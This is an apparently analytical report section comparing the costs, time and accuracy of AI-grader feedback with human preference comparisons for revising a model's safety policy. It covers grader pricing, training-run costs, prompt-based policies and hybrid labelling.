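| GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 1.00 | 50.00 |

Grader prices have fallen quickly. In July, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported that OpenAI was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens. Two months later its successor, GPT-6 Luna, cost half that, or $0.10, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). OpenAI's *Pricing* still lists a 2023 version of GPT-4 at $30, 300 times the price of GPT-6 Luna. Cost estimates from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, including the one by Lee and colleagues at Google that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones.

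At current prices, the grader in the 2024 experiment would cost roughly $70 with Luna, $1,400 with Sol or $7,100 with Astra. It would take about 470,000 requests to check every relevant proposition for the roughly 27,000 synthetic answers and for one answer to each training prompt. These costs are for requests with 1,500 tokens of input and a one-word reply. If the grader wrote 200 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the cost would rise by two thirds.

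But grader costs grow with the length of training, while a set of human comparisons is paid for once. Many current methods have the model write a group of answers to each prompt. With 16 answers per prompt and ten passes through the training prompts, reinforcement learning alone would need about 13 million grader requests. Those would cost about $2,000 with Luna, $40,000 with Sol and $200,000 with Astra, so using Sol would cost more than the $30,000 for new human ratings. An ordinary reward model also has to score every answer, but it does so once, while the grader does so 13 to 18 times.

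Caching can restore much of the saving, because most of the grader's prompt is the same each time. If 1,200 of the 1,500 input tokens come from the cache, Sol's cost falls from $40,000 to about $10,000. A company that runs its own grader pays for computation instead of these list prices.

### Training costs against feedback costs

No AI company appears to have published a full account of what one policy revision cost, but figures for one open model, Olmo 3, suggest the size of the cost that both methods share. Lambert quotes its developers at the research institute Ai2, who continued reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce a 32-billion-parameter model. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that run cost about $226,000. A small model that needed 2,000 GPU-hours would cost $4,000 to train at the same price.

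The next table combines these figures with an assumed editing cost of $3,000, which would cover the $1,400 in Sol requests and a few days of staff time. The shared cost includes only training, so adding the cost of deciding and testing would lower every percentage.

| Case | $H$ | $E$ | $S$ | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, new ratings only | $30,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | 79% |
| Olmo's long run, new ratings only | $30,000 | $3,000 | $226,000 | 11% |
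| Olmo's long run, full data contract | $500,000 | $3,000 | $226,000 | 68% |

Editing rules instead of collecting new comparisons saves a lot when the model is cheap to train or the company would have to sign a large data contract. The saving is modest when a company with its own raters revises one rule for a model that is expensive to train. If the training run would have happened anyway, its cost shouldn't be counted as part of the revision, and the saving approaches the full difference in feedback costs.

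### Elapsed time

Collecting human comparisons takes weeks, even with ample funding. Lambert describes a typical six-week contract with weekly deliveries. The first weeks go to calibration, and a larger share of the early batches is discarded than of the later ones. The team hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and programming, the buyer has to book the work weeks ahead.

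For the original Olmo 3 model, supervised training and its checks took about two days, preference training took several days, and reinforcement learning took about five. A later reinforcement learning run took 21 days.

Suppose a company needs two weeks to decide a policy, two to train the model and one to test it. Collecting new comparisons takes another six weeks, while editing the rules and tuning the grader takes one. If the steps run one after another, the whole change takes 11 weeks with new comparisons and six with edited rules.

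Some steps can run in parallel. The company can find raters while it is still discussing the policy, audit each batch of labels as it arrives, and write test prompts as soon as the wording is final. It can't start reinforcement learning until the reward is ready, but it can begin training on example answers before that. It has to finish training the model before it can run the final test.

Faster feedback can make writing the test prompts the bottleneck. On the editing route, only three weeks pass between the final wording and the end of training. If the prompts take four weeks to write, the company has to wait for them, and the total rises to seven weeks. On the human route, there is ample time to write them during the eight weeks of labelling and training.

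A fixed release schedule can also cancel the time saved by editing. If the next training run starts eight weeks after work on the revision begins, the edited rules are ready in week three and the human comparisons in week eight. Either can be used in that run, so users see the change on the same day. Editing has the advantage if the company settles the policy later than planned, when there is still time to change a rule but not to collect six weeks of labels.

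### When a policy in the prompt costs more than training

A policy-reading model needs no training run for a revision, but it has to process the policy with every request. Let $L$ be the length of the policy in tokens, $c$ the price per token of reading it, and $K$ the cost of training the model to follow the rule without the text. After $N$ requests, reading has cost $NLc$. Training becomes cheaper when

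$$N > \frac{K}{Lc}$$

Including a 10,000-token policy in a prompt costs a tenth of a cent per request at Sol's cached price. If training costs $226,000, as in the Olmo example, it becomes cheaper than including the policy after 226 million requests. That number falls to about 11 million at Sol's full input price and rises to about 2.3 billion at Luna's cached price.

Only requests made before the next revision count toward this threshold, because each revision requires training the model again. If the policy changes every month, reaching 226 million requests takes about 7.5 million a day. A very popular chatbot could easily exceed that, but most business assistants would not. Training therefore compares best with using the prompt when traffic is heavy and revisions are rare.

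The cached price applies only if requests arrive close together. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. Reading the stored text costs between 2.5% and 10% of the normal price, depending on the model. A service that receives one request every few hours pays the full price each time.

A trained model can also cost more to run. If the extra cost per request is $p$, the threshold becomes $K/(Lc-p)$, and training never pays for itself if $p$ is at least as large as $Lc$. For example, OpenAI charges $25 per million training tokens to fine-tune GPT-4.1, an older model, and the tuned model costs $1 more per million input tokens and $4 more per million output tokens. For a 500-token question and a 300-token answer, the surcharge is $0.0017. Reading a 10,000-token policy from the cache costs $0.005, so a training run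 of two million tokens, at $50, pays for itself after about 15,000 requests. Reading a 2,000-token policy costs only $0.001, which is less than the surcharge, so leaving it in the prompt is cheaper.

OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new users and is winding it down, so most outside developers who want to train a rule into a model now need an open model or another provider. Accuracy matters as well as cost, since the classifier BabelGuard applied new rules more accurately after training on them than when they were only in its input.

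### When human comparisons are worth buying

Some qualities are hard to express as rules. Mu and colleagues give the example of essay quality, which would take considerable effort to define with explicit criteria. A person comparing two essays can prefer one without being able to name a rule that the other broke. Results from Mu and colleagues' grader suggest a similar limit within safety training. The largest grader recognized threatening language with 99.6% accuracy, but was right only 82.9% of the time about whether an answer was complete and accurate.

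Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Averaging reduces noise but not bias. Suppose a company wants to know what share of users find a new style of refusal respectful, and an AI grader's estimate is off by 10 percentage points however many times the company runs it. If users' votes are unbiased, an estimate from 25 votes has a standard error of at most 10 points, and one from 400 votes has a standard error of at most 2.5. A few hundred human votes would then be a better purchase than a million grader requests.

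Human comparisons are also worth collecting when reasonable people disagree about where a boundary should be, such as how much a model should say about car thieves' methods. A grader will consistently apply whatever line the editor draws, which hides the disagreement. Comparisons from a varied group of people can show where opinions differ. This spending belongs partly under the cost of deciding the policy, since the comparisons mainly help the company choose a rule.

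People are also the better choice if no available grader is accurate enough. Let $c_h$ and $c_g$ be the prices of a human label and a grader's label, and $e_h$ and $e_g$ their error rates. If each wrong label causes a loss of $\ell$, the human label is worth its price when

$$\ell > \frac{c_h - c_g}{e_g - e_h}$$

If a human label costs $5 and is wrong 5% of the time, while a grader's label costs one cent and is wrong 11% of the time, the company should pay for the human label when a mistake costs more than about $83. Misjudging whether an answer gives away part of a weapon design could easily cost that much, but misjudging whether an apology is short probably wouldn't.

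The formula applies only if people make fewer mistakes than the grader. If they don't, it makes no sense to pay more for their labels, however large the loss. Ordinary raters often disagree with each other on safety comparisons, so a company with a difficult policy may need experts, who charge more.

### Combining rules and human data

Advocates of rules can reply that a company can use both rules and human comparisons, since the rule-based reward already works alongside a reward model trained on human comparisons. OpenAI suggests using rules to enforce specific instructions, such as avoiding slang, and human feedback for qualities like overall coherence.

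A company can also have a grader label most of the data and people label the difficult cases, as in research Lambert describes. With the prices and error rates above, sending 10% of cases to people brings the average cost to $0.51 per label. If those cases contain 60% of the grader's mistakes, the overall error rate falls from 11% to 4.9%, about the same as using only human labels, at a tenth of the price. But this works only if the difficult cases can be recognized. If the grader misapplies a rule with high confidence, those cases will look easy and won't be sent to people.

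Human labels can still become outdated when they are combined with written rules. They last longest when they cover qualities that policy revisions seldom change, such as clear writing and useful explanations. In the 2024 experiments, adding human safety ratings to a rule-based reward left F1 almost unchanged and raised the share of well-styled refusals by about seven percentage points. A company would have to decide whether that gain justifies collecting about 27,000 ratings, especially if the next revision changes what a good refusal looks like.

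Lambert recommends that newcomers try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human data eventually. Many in the industry still regard their human data as a major competitive advantage, but he notes that researchers have not established whether such data gives finer control over a finished product.
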